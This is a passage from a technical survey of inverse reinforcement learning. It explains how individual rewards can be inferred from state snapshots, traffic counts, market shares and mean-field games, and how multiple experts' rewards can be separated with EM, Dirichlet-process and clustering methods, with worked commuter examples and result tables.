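A snapshot is evidence about a reward only if the state would be more likely under some rewards than others. To calculate those likelihoods, the observer has to know the dynamics. Without them, a robot can't tell whether Alice put the toy train where it is or the train moved there by itself. Shah and colleagues assume the dynamics are known. Lindner and colleagues assume a simulator. They also found it hard to train accurate backward models, and they limited the simulated pasts to ten steps or fewer because errors accumulate.

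The inference also depends on how long the observer assumes Alice has been acting. If the observer assumes only one or two steps, almost any goal could explain the room. If the observer assumes too many, the intact vase still suggests that she avoids breaking it, but she seems to care little about apples, because someone who wanted them would have collected far more than two in 100 steps.

The observer also needs a baseline, an estimate of how the room would look if Alice had wanted something else or done nothing. The baseline depends partly on the room's starting state. If the basket may already have contained apples, the apples in it are weaker evidence that she wanted them. When Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting position, the robot began to avoid the distant vase, because its inference now included pasts in which she had walked near the vase. The robot behaved better, but only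 because it had less accurate information about her. Deep RLSP largely drops information about the starting state, which makes training easier but weakens the baseline.

A state may not reveal preferences that are satisfied without human effort. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but Shah and colleagues point out that it does so in spite of human action, so their method would not infer this preference. Other preferences remain unsatisfied, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An observer who doesn't know how else Bob could have spent his time will conclude that he doesn't mind the mess. Both methods also assume that one person produced the state, but in a shared home each person's choices limit what the others can do.

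## What do population totals reveal about individual rewards?

City planners and companies often have only totals, such as vehicle counts on each road, the number of trips between two districts, or each product's share of sales. To infer individual preferences from these totals, a researcher has to make assumptions about how people differ and affect one another.

### Average values from market shares

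Economists solved the simplest version of this problem for market shares. In 1994, Steven Berry showed how to convert shares into average values. His starting point is the soft-optimal model, in which the share s_j of option j is proportional to exp(δ_j), where δ_j is its average value to the population. The log ratio of two shares is therefore the difference in average value:

log(s_j / s_k) = δ_j − δ_k

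Suppose 10,000 commuters choose among Alice's original three routes. One morning, 5,000 take the motorway, 2,500 the street and 2,500 the park route. The log ratio of motorway to street is log 2 = 0.69, so the motorway's reward is 0.69 higher on average. The motorway is ten minutes faster, so each extra minute reduces the reward by 0.069. The park and the street have equal shares, so scenery has a weight of zero. These weights match those from Alice's own log. If everyone shares her tastes, one morning's totals are as informative as a log of 10,000 of her trips.

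This requires a count for every route. A single counter on the motorway would show only that half the drivers use it, which leaves the same curve of possible weights as Alice's durations did.

The calculation also attributes the whole difference between the motorway and the street to time. If drivers find the motorway stressful, and the stress costs them 0.5, then the ten minutes must be worth 1.19. Berry allows for this by adding a term ξ_j for everything about an option that the researcher did not record:

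δ_j = β·x_j − αp_j + ξ_j

Here x_j contains the recorded features, p_j is the price, and β and α are the weights to estimate. With enough options or markets, a researcher can regress the average values on the features. But good products tend to cost more, so a simple regression makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are. Economists correct for this with an instrument, a variable that changes the price but not the hidden quality, such as the cost of a raw material.

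### When tastes vary

In Berry's simple model, everyone has the same weights. If the city closes the park route, the model predicts that its 2,500 drivers will split between the motorway and the street in the existing two-to-one ratio. The motorway would then carry 6,667 cars.

But the original totals could also come from a mixed population. Perhaps a quarter of the drivers are always in a hurry and take the motorway, while the rest don't care about time or scenery and choose a route at random. The motorway then gets 2,500 hurried drivers and a third of the other 7,500, which again makes 5,000. After the closure, however, it would carry only 6,250 cars, because the indifferent drivers would divide evenly between the two remaining routes.

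Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes introduced a method for such populations in 1995 and applied it to twenty years of American car sales. Each person i has a personal deviation ν_i from the average weights, and the predicted share is an average over people:

s_j = E_i[exp(δ_j + ν_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(δ_k + ν_i·x_k)]

The average values no longer have a simple formula, but a program can find them by repeating the update

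δ_j ← δ_j + log(observed share) − log(predicted share)

The procedure raises the value of any option whose predicted share is too low. For any assumed spread of tastes, it finds average values that reproduce the shares exactly, so the shares from one market cannot show how much tastes vary. How the shares change when the options change can show this. For example, if the motorway carries 6,250 cars after the closure, that total fits the mixed population but not the uniform one. Logging the same drivers for several days could distinguish the two populations without a closure.

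### Why congestion complicates the fit

A traffic count on a road is harder to interpret than a market share because it combines drivers with different starting points and destinations. The drivers also slow one another down, so the travel times that influence their choices depend on those same choices.

Traffic engineers commonly calculate the time on a road as

time = time when empty × (1 + 0.15 × (flow / capacity)⁴)

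In one example, 10,000 drivers choose between a motorway with a capacity of 5,000 cars, which takes 20 minutes when empty, and a street that always takes 30. If each minute of travel lowers a driver's reward by 0.1, about 5,970 drivers settle on the motorway, which slows it to 26.1 minutes. At that point, the travel times that result from drivers' choices lead to those same choices. An analyst who used the empty-road time would divide the log ratio of the shares, 0.39, by a time difference of 10 minutes instead of 3.9. The estimated penalty per minute would be 0.039, less than half the true value.

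The analyst could avoid this error by measuring the actual times on every road. With only a few sensors, however, most times must come from the model. Each candidate reward implies different flows and therefore different times, so the program has to solve for the equilibrium again whenever it changes the reward.

In *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data*, Guarda and Qian (2022) trace attempts to estimate route preferences from traffic counts back to 1974. The first method required a count on every road. Early methods also ignored congestion by treating travel times as fixed, which a 1990 study found biased the estimates. Most later work accounted for congestion but assumed that drivers care only about travel time.

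Guarda and Qian allow several features, such as cost, reliability and the number of traffic incidents. They choose the weights θ that minimise the squared gap between the counts and the equilibrium flows:

minimise over θ: Σ_a (count on road a − flow on road a under θ)²

The researchers also provide statistical tests of whether each feature affects drivers' choices. On artificial data, the method recovered the true weights, and the tests reliably identified the features that mattered. Noise in the counts and in the assumed number of trips between zones had little effect on the results. The researchers then applied the method to Fresno, California, using data from before and during the COVID-19 outbreak.

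The number of trips between zones is a separate source of uncertainty. Guarda and Qian note that traffic counts may not determine this number even when every road has a sensor. A bridge may be busy because travellers strongly prefer it, or just because many people live on one side and work on the other.

### Commuters in Los Angeles

Hong and Kim (2026), in *Learning Behavioral Parameters of Network Equilibrium Models from Aggregate Mobility Data*, combine three kinds of totals to estimate how commuters in Los Angeles County choose a workplace, a mode of transport and a route. The first is a table of how many residents of each census tract work in each of the other tracts. The second is the share of each tract's residents who drive alone, carpool, use public transport, walk or cycle. The third is a set of morning traffic counts from 1,593 freeway detectors.

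In this model, a commuter chooses a workplace, then a mode, then a route, with a soft-optimal choice at each level. The value of a workplace depends on its distance, the number of jobs there and how well its industries match those of the workers in the home tract. The value of a mode depends on its travel time and a constant for that mode, and the value of a route depends on its congested travel time. The expected value at each level also counts toward the value of the choice above it, so congestion can change where people work as well as which route they take.

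As in maximum entropy IRL, the method maximises entropy while matching the recorded averages, and the resulting weights are the estimated tastes. To account for congestion, the method subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the entropy:

Σ_a ∫₀^(f_a) g_a(w) dw

where g_a(w) is the time on road a when w cars use it, and f_a is the flow. Adding one more car to the road increases the integral by the time that driver would spend there. At the optimum, therefore, each driver responds to her own travel time, and the program finds the tastes and the equilibrium together. With 2.7 million unknowns, this takes about 7.5 minutes.

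Three scale parameters are still unknown. One controls how sharply people respond to differences between workplaces, another does the same for travel modes, and the third, λ, is the penalty for an hour on a route. The averages cannot determine these scales, because for each setting of them the program finds tastes that reproduce the same averages. Hong and Kim instead choose the scales that best predict workplaces in 225 tracts excluded from the first step, subject to limits on the errors in mode shares and traffic counts.

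| | All scales set to 1 | Scales chosen by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on log of jobs | 0.688 | 0.641 |
| Weight on distance, per km | −0.015 | −0.023 |
| Weight on log of distance | −0.465 | −0.413 |
| Weight on industry match | 5.036 | 4.438 |
| Weight on a mode's travel time, per hour | 0.618 | −0.305 |
| Workplace prediction loss | 4.097 | 4.069 |
| Average error in mode shares, percentage points | 4.448 | 4.118 |
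| Error in log traffic counts | 1.785 | 1.785 |
| Commuters assigned to the right pair of tracts | 78.5% | 80.4% |

With the chosen scales, doubling the number of jobs at a workplace multiplies its odds by 1.6, and a workplace 20 km away has 40% lower odds than one 10 km away. An extra hour of travel lowers a mode's odds by 26%. With all scales set to 1, the same data imply that commuters prefer slower modes.

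Hong and Kim regard the change of sign as the main reason to calibrate the scales. The two versions predict almost equally well, even though one implies that people like travel time and the other that they dislike it, so predictive accuracy is weak evidence about people's tastes. The table may also slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the scales using the same 225 tracts.

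Two other results suggest caution about the estimates. The chosen value of λ is 0.037, so an extra hour on a route lowers its odds by less than 4%, which seems implausibly small. The error in the log counts is 1.785, so the model's traffic is typically wrong by a factor of about six, even after the researchers correct for the difference in overall volume. Hong and Kim leave open whether their estimates agree with those from household travel surveys.

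### A reward for society or for each person

Traffic is an example of a mean-field game, a model of a population so large that no single person noticeably affects the whole. Each person responds to the distribution μ of people over states, such as how many are on each road. This distribution describes many people at one moment, whereas the state distributions in f-IRL describe how one agent divides its time. A person's reward r(s, a, μ) can depend on μ as well as on her own state s and action a. The population is in equilibrium when nobody can do better by changing only her own policy, and everyone's policies together produce μ.

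An obvious way to apply IRL is to treat the population as one large agent. Its state is μ, its action is the policy that everyone follows, and its reward is the average over the population:

r̄(μ, π) = Σ_s μ(s) Σ_a π(a | s) r(s, a, μ)

Jiachen Yang and co-authors took this approach in a 2018 method. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is valid only if people fully cooperate. A single agent controlling everyone would maximise the average reward, but people acting in their own interest usually do not.

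For example, suppose 10,000 drivers each take the faster of two roads. The motorway takes 20 minutes plus two minutes for every 1,000 cars on it, and the street always takes 30 minutes. The drivers settle at 5,000 on the motorway, where both roads take 30 minutes. A central planner would send only 2,500 cars to the motorway, which would then take 25 minutes, and the average journey would fall to 28.75 minutes.

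Drivers care only about their own travel time and ignore the delay they cause, but a population-level learner treats their observed split between the motorway and the street as the best one for society. With 5,000 cars on the motorway, one more would add 40 minutes to total travel time (30 for its own driver and ten for everyone else combined), while on the street it would add only 30. The learner can explain the split only by inferring that drivers value using the motorway as much as saving ten minutes.

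The two approaches agree if everyone receives the group's average reward, as might be true of delivery vans that belong to one company. They also agree if the crowd affects neither travel times nor rewards, because what is best for each person is then best on average. Chen and colleagues add that an equilibrium is socially optimal whenever it is the only one. The motorway example contradicts this, since its only equilibrium split wastes time.

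### Inferring the individual's reward

Chen and colleagues' own method estimates the crowd's distribution μ_E from the data and holds it fixed. It then looks for a reward under which the observed policy π_E is the best response to that crowd:

maximise over r: J(μ_E, π_E) − max_π J(μ_E, π)

where J is one person's expected total reward. The difference is zero if nobody could do better alone, and negative otherwise. Holding the crowd fixed turns the problem into ordinary IRL for one person, so the program does not have to solve for a new equilibrium with every reward. The researchers prove that with unlimited data the true reward is among the solutions, though so is the all-zero reward.

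An experiment compared the two methods on five simulated populations of 100 agents. Each method learned a reward from ten games. The researchers then changed the dynamics and measured how far the socially optimal policy for the learned reward was from the one for the true reward, so lower numbers are better.

| Simulated population | Cooperative? | Individual-level method | Population-level method |
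|---|---|---|---|
| Firms investing in quality | No | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Computers exposed to malware | No | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | No | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Virus infection | Yes | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Choosing left or right | Yes | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The individual-level method did clearly better in the first two populations. In rock-paper-scissors, the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. When the researchers instead measured the reward agents would earn, the differences were modest, and the population-level method did slightly better in both cooperative populations.

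The individual-level method also had more data. It used 100 trajectories from each game, one from every agent, while the population-level method used only a single sequence of distributions and policies. Obtaining even that sequence takes more than counting the people in each state, because an observer also needs to know how often people in each state choose each action to estimate the shared policy.

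### What the maximum entropy methods need

More recent methods apply maximum causal entropy IRL to mean-field games. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) studies populations whose overall distribution stays constant. Its method requires the learned policy to keep this distribution constant, in addition to the usual feature matching. The reward can be a flexible function of state, action and population distribution, whereas most earlier methods used a weighted sum of a few features.

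The test used simulated drivers who choose the main road 85% of the time in light traffic but only 20% in heavy traffic. A reward that adds a value for the traffic level to a value for the road favours the same road in all conditions, so it cannot reproduce this reversal. It predicted 73% in light traffic and 48% in heavy traffic, with an overall error of 11.6%. The flexible reward had an error of 0.1%, but it had 12 parameters with which to fit four choice probabilities, and the researchers calculated its inputs from the drivers' known policy. The test therefore shows that the method can represent this behaviour, but it does not show how well the method would learn from limited data.

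*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) adapts the approach to people who care about their average reward over the long run, without discounting. In one test, computer owners decide when to repair a machine infected with malware. A machine's severity x runs from 0 to 0.9 and tends to rise until the owner repairs it. The owner's reward is

−0.1x − 1.0·x·m − 0.4·(1 if the owner repairs)

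where m is the average severity in the population. At equilibrium, m = 0.317 and owners repair their machines once severity reaches 0.5. The learned policy was similar, with a largest error of 0.14 in any probability. A second test, with customers who choose between two service providers, had a largest error of 0.07.

Neither test shows that the method recovered the reward. In the malware example, the average severity m never changes, so x and x·m stay in the same proportion and the data can determine only their combined weight, −0.1 − 0.317 = −0.417. An owner who dislikes malware at that rate and ignores everyone else would behave the same way. If a software patch halved m, the combined weight would shrink to −0.259 under the true reward but stay at −0.417 for the owner who ignores everyone else. To separate the two weights, an observer needs data in which m varies.

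As described, none of the three individual-level methods, from 2022, 2025 and 2026, works from headcounts alone, because each estimates its inputs from individual trajectories of states and actions. However, the 2026 paper proves that long-run feature expectations depend only on how often each action occurs in each state. If the population's distribution is constant, an observer could estimate them at one moment by counting how many people in each state take each action, without following anyone. The same is true of the discounted version, because everyone starts from the constant distribution. Counting only the people in each state would not be enough, because it omits their actions.

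### Different rules, same totals

Social scientists call the attempt to learn about individuals from group totals "ecological inference". It is difficult because many combinations of individual behaviour can add up to the same totals.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 commuters, of whom 600 are parents in District A and 200 are parents in District B. A counter shows that 440 commuters from A and 280 from B take the motorway. The table gives three rules that produce exactly these totals, and the share of each group that takes the motorway under each rule.

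| Rule | Parents in A | Others in A | Parents in B | Others in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents prefer the motorway | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Only the district matters | 44% | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Parents avoid the motorway | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |

In the soft-optimal model, the first rule implies that parents value the motorway 1.8 units more than other commuters do, while the third implies that they value it about half a unit less. District A still sends more cars to the motorway under the third rule, perhaps because it is closer to the junction. If 400 more parents replaced other commuters in B, the first rule would predict 440 motorway trips, the second 280 and the third 240.

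The totals do limit the possible rates. District A has only 400 other commuters, so at least 40 of its 440 motorway drivers must be parents, which puts the parents' rate between 7% and 73%. If a researcher assumes that each group behaves the same way in both districts, solving for the two rates gives the first rule. But the researcher cannot test that assumption using totals from only two districts.

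The sociologist William Robinson gave a well-known example in 1950. In the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had lower rates of illiteracy, yet immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country. They tended to settle in states where the rest of the population was more literate.

Hong and Kim face the same problem in Los Angeles. They know how many residents of each tract work in each other tract, and how many use each mode, but not which modes people use to reach which workplaces. They fill in the missing data by assuming that a tract's mode shares are the same for all its workplaces, apart from limits on how far people walk or cycle. If 10% of a tract's residents use public transport, they assume that 10% of the commuters to each workplace do, whether the journey takes 20 minutes or two hours. People probably use public transport more often where it is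 fast. The assumption hides this pattern, so commuters may seem less averse to long journeys than they are. A household travel survey records each person's workplace and mode together, so even a small one could show how large the error is.

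## How can experts with different rewards be told apart?

Commuters in one city can drive to work through a park or along an ordinary street. Both routes take 30 minutes, and half of all trips go through the park. These traffic counts fit two explanations. Commuters may all be indifferent to scenery, so that they share one reward and both routes earn it equally well. Or half of them may like the park and the other half dislike it, in which case there are two rewards, each with its own best route.

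Suppose scenery has a weight of +3 for half the commuters and −3 for the rest. With λ = 1, those who like the park drive through it on 95% of trips, and those who dislike it do so on 5%. The pooled share is 50%, so a single reward fitted to the pooled data gives scenery a weight of zero, even though every commuter cares about it.

A single fitted weight also does not equal the average taste. If three quarters of commuters have a weight of +3 and the rest have −3, the average weight is 1.5. Together they take the park on 73% of trips, which corresponds to a fitted weight of only 0.98. Someone who already takes the park on 95% of trips can hardly take it more often, so strong tastes count for less in the pooled share than in the average.

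Pooling can even change which option appears best. AI developers commonly train language models by asking many people which of two answers is better and fitting one reward to all the choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when people differ in ways that the data do not record. They proved that if every pair of answers appears equally often, the standard fit ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each alternative. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A averages 60%, because 60% of people prefer it to B and 60% to C. B averages 70%, because 40% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. The fitted reward therefore puts B first, although most people prefer A. If C were not in the data, the fitted reward would put A first.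 The researchers proposed fitting a distribution of scores to each answer, so that a wide spread can reveal hidden disagreement.

For the commuters, it helps to know which trips the same person made. If their weights are +3 and −3, a person takes the same route on both trips 91% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If everyone is indifferent and chooses afresh each morning, this happens 50% of the time. Two trips per person can therefore reveal differences in taste that anonymous trips cannot, however many are recorded.

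### Taste or habit

Indifferent people may also repeat a route out of habit, though. Suppose nobody cares about scenery, but everyone gains 2.3 units of reward by taking the same route as last time, because a familiar drive takes less thought. Each commuter then repeats the previous route 91% of the time, and half the traffic still goes through the park. The totals and the rate of repetition match those in the city with divided tastes, even though everyone here has the same reward.

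Economists have long faced this problem. People who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year, either because unemployment harms their prospects or because they already differed from other workers. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguished these explanations and showed that persistent differences between people can easily be mistaken for an effect of past experience.

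Longer records help distinguish a habit from a fixed taste, because only the habit fades over time. The table shows how often a commuter's later trip takes the same route as her first.

| Trips after the first | Different tastes | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 91% | 84% |
| 5 | 91% | 68% |
| 10 | 91% | 57% |

A driver's next choice after an exception also helps distinguish taste from habit. After driving through the park three times and then taking the street, she has a 95% chance of returning to the park on the next trip if her choices reflect taste, but only a 9% chance if they reflect habit.

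Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, worked out how long such records need to be. In a simple case where past choices don't affect the current one, three observations per person are enough if people's circumstances vary and the types respond differently to those changes. If each choice can also depend on the previous one, six can be enough, as long as the pattern of dependence stays the same over time.

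An outside disruption can separate taste from habit even without individual records. Suppose the city closes the park road for a month, so everyone has to take the street. If commuters differ in taste, they return to their preferred routes when the road reopens, and the park's share is 50% on the first morning. If they choose by habit, they have become used to the street, and the park's share is 9% on the first morning and 43% on the tenth.

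Real commuters probably have both tastes and habits, and their goals may vary from day to day. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) give the example of a driver who wants to reach the shop safely one day and is rushing to a meeting the next. It would be a mistake to treat all her trips as if they reflected one taste, so a researcher has to decide whether to assign each reward to a person or to a trip.

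### Fitting a fixed number of rewards

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume that each record comes from one of K rewards, but that which one is unknown. A record can be a single trip or all the trips that one person made. They treat the missing reward labels as incomplete data and use expectation-maximisation (EM), which is also used to fill gaps in a trajectory.

The algorithm starts with random reward weights θ_k and a share ρ_k for each group. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability u_ik that record i belongs to group k:

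u_ik = ρ_k ∏_t π_k(a_t | s_t) / Σ_j ρ_j ∏_t π_j(a_t | s_t)

where π_k is the policy of a soft-optimal expert with weights θ_k. In the maximisation step, it updates each group's share and weights:

ρ_k = (1/N) Σ_i u_ik

θ_k = argmax_θ Σ_i u_ik Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

The second formula is ordinary maximum likelihood IRL, except that each record is weighted by its probability of belonging to the group. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

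Suppose the algorithm has two linked trips from each commuter in the divided city and starts with equal shares and weights of +1 and −1. Someone who took the park twice then has an 88% probability of belonging to the group with the positive weight. The first three updates raise that weight to 1.7, 2.5 and 2.9, and it converges to the true value of 3. If the algorithm instead treats every trip as a separate record, the weights stay at +1 and −1, because anonymous trips fit those values as well as any other pair of opposite weights. Even with linked trips, the weights never move if both start at zero, because every commuter then seems equally likely to belong to either group.

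Two trips per person are still too few to determine both the sizes and the weights of the groups. A city where 54% of commuters have a weight of 2.4 and 46% have −4.6 would produce the same frequencies of zero, one and two park trips. With three trips per person, only the true pair of groups fits the frequencies.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested EM in a small grid with puddles. One expert avoided the puddles on the way to the goal and the other ignored them. The researchers gave EM 12 unlabelled paths and allowed up to five groups. EM found two distinct policies and three duplicates. Either expert might have taken one of the paths, and after the first round EM gave that path a 30% probability of belonging to the expert who avoided puddles.

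In a driving simulator, a person imitated four styles, such as avoiding collisions but being willing to leave the road, or hitting every car while staying on the road. The learner then saw a new drive in one of these styles and had to continue in the same way. EM did better than both learning from the new drive alone and pooling all the drives as if they came from one expert.

The method chooses actions for a new driver by averaging the groups' rewards, weighted by the probability that the driver belongs to each group. For a new commuter in the divided city, the average weight on scenery is zero, the same as in the pooled fit. After she drives through the park once, that average rises to 2.7. Such an average is appropriate for choosing one action under uncertainty, but the pooled fit never improves with evidence about the individual.

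### When a good fit gives bad rewards

EM's result can depend on its starting point, as it can when trajectories have gaps. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) tried to avoid this in *LiMIIRL* by grouping paths with similar feature totals and starting EM from those groups. They tested this in 100 random grid worlds, each with three kinds of expert who preferred different ground, such as water or grass. Lower numbers are better in every row.

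| | Random start | Start from grouped totals | Given the true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of EM | 17.2 | 3.4 | – |
| Misfit to new paths | 20.05 | 19.65 | 19.65 |
| Error in grouping | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Error in rewards | 6.75 | 3.70 | 3.65 |

The fit to new paths was almost the same in all three cases, but the error in the rewards was nearly twice as large with random starts. Running EM from many starting points and keeping the most likely result may therefore not find good rewards.

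Snoswell and colleagues also applied the method to taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. They estimated about three groups, and 85–90% of drivers appeared to share a preference for roads with higher speed limits. Nobody knows the true groups, and the researchers point out that some may reflect passengers' requests for the cheapest or fastest route.

Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018) observe in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* that a group can also be a sign that the reward is missing a feature. If Alice drives through the park only when it is dry, a learner with no weather data may attribute her trips to two drivers, one who likes the park and one who dislikes it. If weather were added as a feature, a single reward would explain all her trips.

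*A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used EM on data from real students. A computer tutor let students choose whether to study a worked example, solve the problem alone or share the work with the tutor. The researchers selected 53 records of students who had learned well. Their method predicted students' choices better than four other imitation methods, and better than two reinforcement learning policies trained on 1,819 and 2,716 records.

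These results show that grouping students helps predict what they will do. They are weaker evidence that the students wanted different things, because the method fits a policy to each group directly, and groups with different habits would also have different policies. Students may also change goals partway through, for instance from understanding the material to finishing quickly. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) therefore divides each record into stretches and lets the reward differ between them. This improved predictions on one educational dataset and three healthcare datasets.

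### Leaving the number of rewards open

Researchers rarely know how many rewards to look for. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, avoid fixing the number by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that always allows for another group. Before the learner considers what is in record i, the probability that it belongs to an existing group k is

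n_k / (N − 1 + α)

and the probability that it starts a new group is

α / (N − 1 + α)

where N is the number of records, n_k is the number of other records already in group k, and α controls how readily new groups form. With α = 1 and nine other records, six in one group and three in another, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%.

Choi and Kim draw samples from the posterior by repeating two steps:

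1. For each record, propose a group using the probabilities above. If the group is new, draw its reward from the prior. Accept the proposal with probability min(1, L*/L), where L* and L are the record's likelihoods under the proposed and current rewards.
2. For each group, propose a small change to its reward in the direction that raises the posterior, plus some random noise, and accept or reject the change by a similar rule.

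The number of groups varies across the samples, and this variation measures how uncertain that number is. The method is also faster than EM, which solves a complete IRL problem for every group in each round.

Choi and Kim tested it on simulated highway driving. Three drivers with different preferences for speed, lanes and collisions each supplied three short drives. The table gives averages over ten datasets. The loss is the reward a driver would give up by following the policy for the learned reward.

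| Method | Loss | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for each drive | 0.52 | – |
| EM with up to three groups | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM with up to six groups | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when the researchers gave it the correct number of groups, three. It often got stuck using fewer, so drivers with different rewards had to share a group, and the result was much worse than not grouping the drives at all. With six groups, it had more chances to find all three drivers.

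In a second test, four players with different styles each played three games of *Mario Bros*. The Dirichlet process found five groups. It put one of the coin collector's games with those of the all-round expert, and it split the enemy killer's games into two groups. Both groups had the same high reward for killing enemies but different penalties for collecting coins. EM with up to four groups, even after 100 restarts, put games by three different players in one group. Neither method used the fact that each player had played three games. Treating a player's games as one record would have kept each player in one group, but it would have assumed that nobody changed style.

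The number of groups still depends partly on the prior. With α = 1, the expected number of groups under the prior is about five for 100 records and about ten for 10,000, whatever the records contain. So finding more groups in a larger dataset doesn't necessarily mean the experts are more varied.

Choi and Kim's rewards are weighted sums of known features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network so that the reward can depend on combinations of features. All the groups share most of the network, which converts descriptions of states into more useful features, and each group has its own weights for the final step. In one test, the reward at each position in a grid depended on how many nearby squares had a certain colour. No weighted sum of the individual squares can express this rule, and the neural method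 did much better than either EM or Choi and Kim's method.

Bighashdel and colleagues also varied the true number of rewards from one to six. Versions of their method that assumed a fixed two or five groups did worse when that number was wrong, while the flexible versions were less sensitive to the true number. The flexible versions worked best with α between 0.5 and 1. Larger values produced too many groups and worse policies, so a researcher who doesn't fix the number of groups still has to choose a setting that affects it.

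People's rewards may also vary gradually instead of falling into groups. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) infer a separate reward for each demonstration but give all the rewards a common prior. Other people's trips can then help estimate the reward of someone with only a few recorded trips, without assuming that they all share the same reward. This seems more realistic if some commuters like the park slightly and others like it a great deal, though it doesn't give a simple list of types.

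### Grouping behaviour first

All of these methods group records together when the same reward explains them. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate grouping from reward learning. Their method, CoMI-IRL, trains a neural network to represent each trajectory as a point, so that similar movements are close together. It links neighbouring points and looks for clusters, without needing to know in advance how many there are. It then fits a reward to each cluster with an adversarial method, GAIL or AIRL.

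The researchers tested it on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations from each of three or six expert policies. They mainly compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns the groups and rewards together. Ess-InfoGAIL must be given the number of groups and the correct labels for a few demonstrations. The table shows its results when given the right number of groups, alongside those of the better version of CoMI-IRL. Grouping scores and reward distances both run from 0 to 1, where a perfect grouping score is 1 and a perfect reward distance is 0.

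| Robot | Policies | Grouping, Ess-InfoGAIL | Grouping, CoMI-IRL | Reward distance, Ess-InfoGAIL | Reward distance, CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 6 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Reacher | 6 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Simple clustering of the original trajectories, without the neural network, also found the groups perfectly for two of the robots, Pusher and Hopper, but it scored only 0.01 on Reacher.

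Both methods grouped Hopper's experts perfectly but still learned inaccurate rewards, with reward distances of 0.70 and 0.56. Potential shaping cannot explain these distances, because the measure ignores differences due to shaping. After sorting the experts correctly, the learner still has to solve an ordinary IRL problem for each group, which was evidently hard here.

Reacher is a robot arm that has to touch one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters, two for each target, because the arm can reach the same place with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depends only on the distance between the fingertip and the target, so both clusters in a pair share the same reward. CoMI-IRL fitted a separate reward to each cluster, and each learned reward penalised the other elbow position, which explains why CoMI-IRL's reward distance was worse than that of Ess-InfoGAIL.

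Mone and colleagues reduced the distance to 0.54 by combining the rewards for each pair, using whichever was higher in each situation. But behaviour alone doesn't show which clusters share a goal. Taking the higher reward also assumes that both have the same scale and zero point, which behaviour doesn't determine either.

The researchers regard the extra clusters as an advantage because a user can choose an elbow position. That is reasonable if the aim is to control a robot, but someone inferring what experts want cannot assume that different behaviour means different rewards. Commuters who live on opposite sides of a city, for example, will form separate clusters even if they have identical tastes, and comparing them can even help to identify the reward they share.

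### When only summaries are left

All of these methods take one full trajectory per record as input. The table shows what happens when each person's record is a summary, and when the only record is a total for everyone.

| Method | One summary per person | Only pooled summaries |
|---|---|---|
| EM | Works if the learner can calculate how likely each summary is under each reward | Cannot assign anyone to a group, and many mixtures fit |
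| Dirichlet process | Works in the same way, but the prior has more influence on the number of groups | The number of groups comes mostly from the prior |
| Deep rewards | Needs counts of visits to each state, because short lists of totals are not enough | Has the same problems as the Dirichlet process, with more flexible rewards |
| Behaviour first | Can cluster the summaries, but cannot separate people whose summaries match | Has nothing to cluster |

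With one summary σ_i per person, EM can use the likelihood that Kangasrääsiö and Kaski developed for summaries:

u_ik ∝ ρ_k P(σ_i | θ_k)

As with Alice's yearly averages, feature totals can be as informative as full trajectories if the maximum entropy model holds. But each person's totals must be kept separate, because Rajasekaran and colleagues show that EM weights them by that person's probability of belonging to each group.

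If commuters may have habits, totals are no longer enough to show whether their rewards differ. Suppose each commuter's record gives only the number of park trips out of ten. In the city where everyone is indifferent but has a habit, 21% of commuters take the park all ten times, 21% never take it, and 6–7% make each number of trips in between. A city without habits could produce almost the same counts if 15% of people always took the park, 15% never did, and the rest had probabilities of taking it spread evenly between 0 and 1. The order of the trips would distinguish the two cities, but the totals don't include it.

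Pooled summaries do not show whether the same people go through the park each day. A learner can still generate varied behaviour from them, as AILAD does with its random input, but it cannot determine whether the variety comes from different people or from the same people behaving differently on different days.

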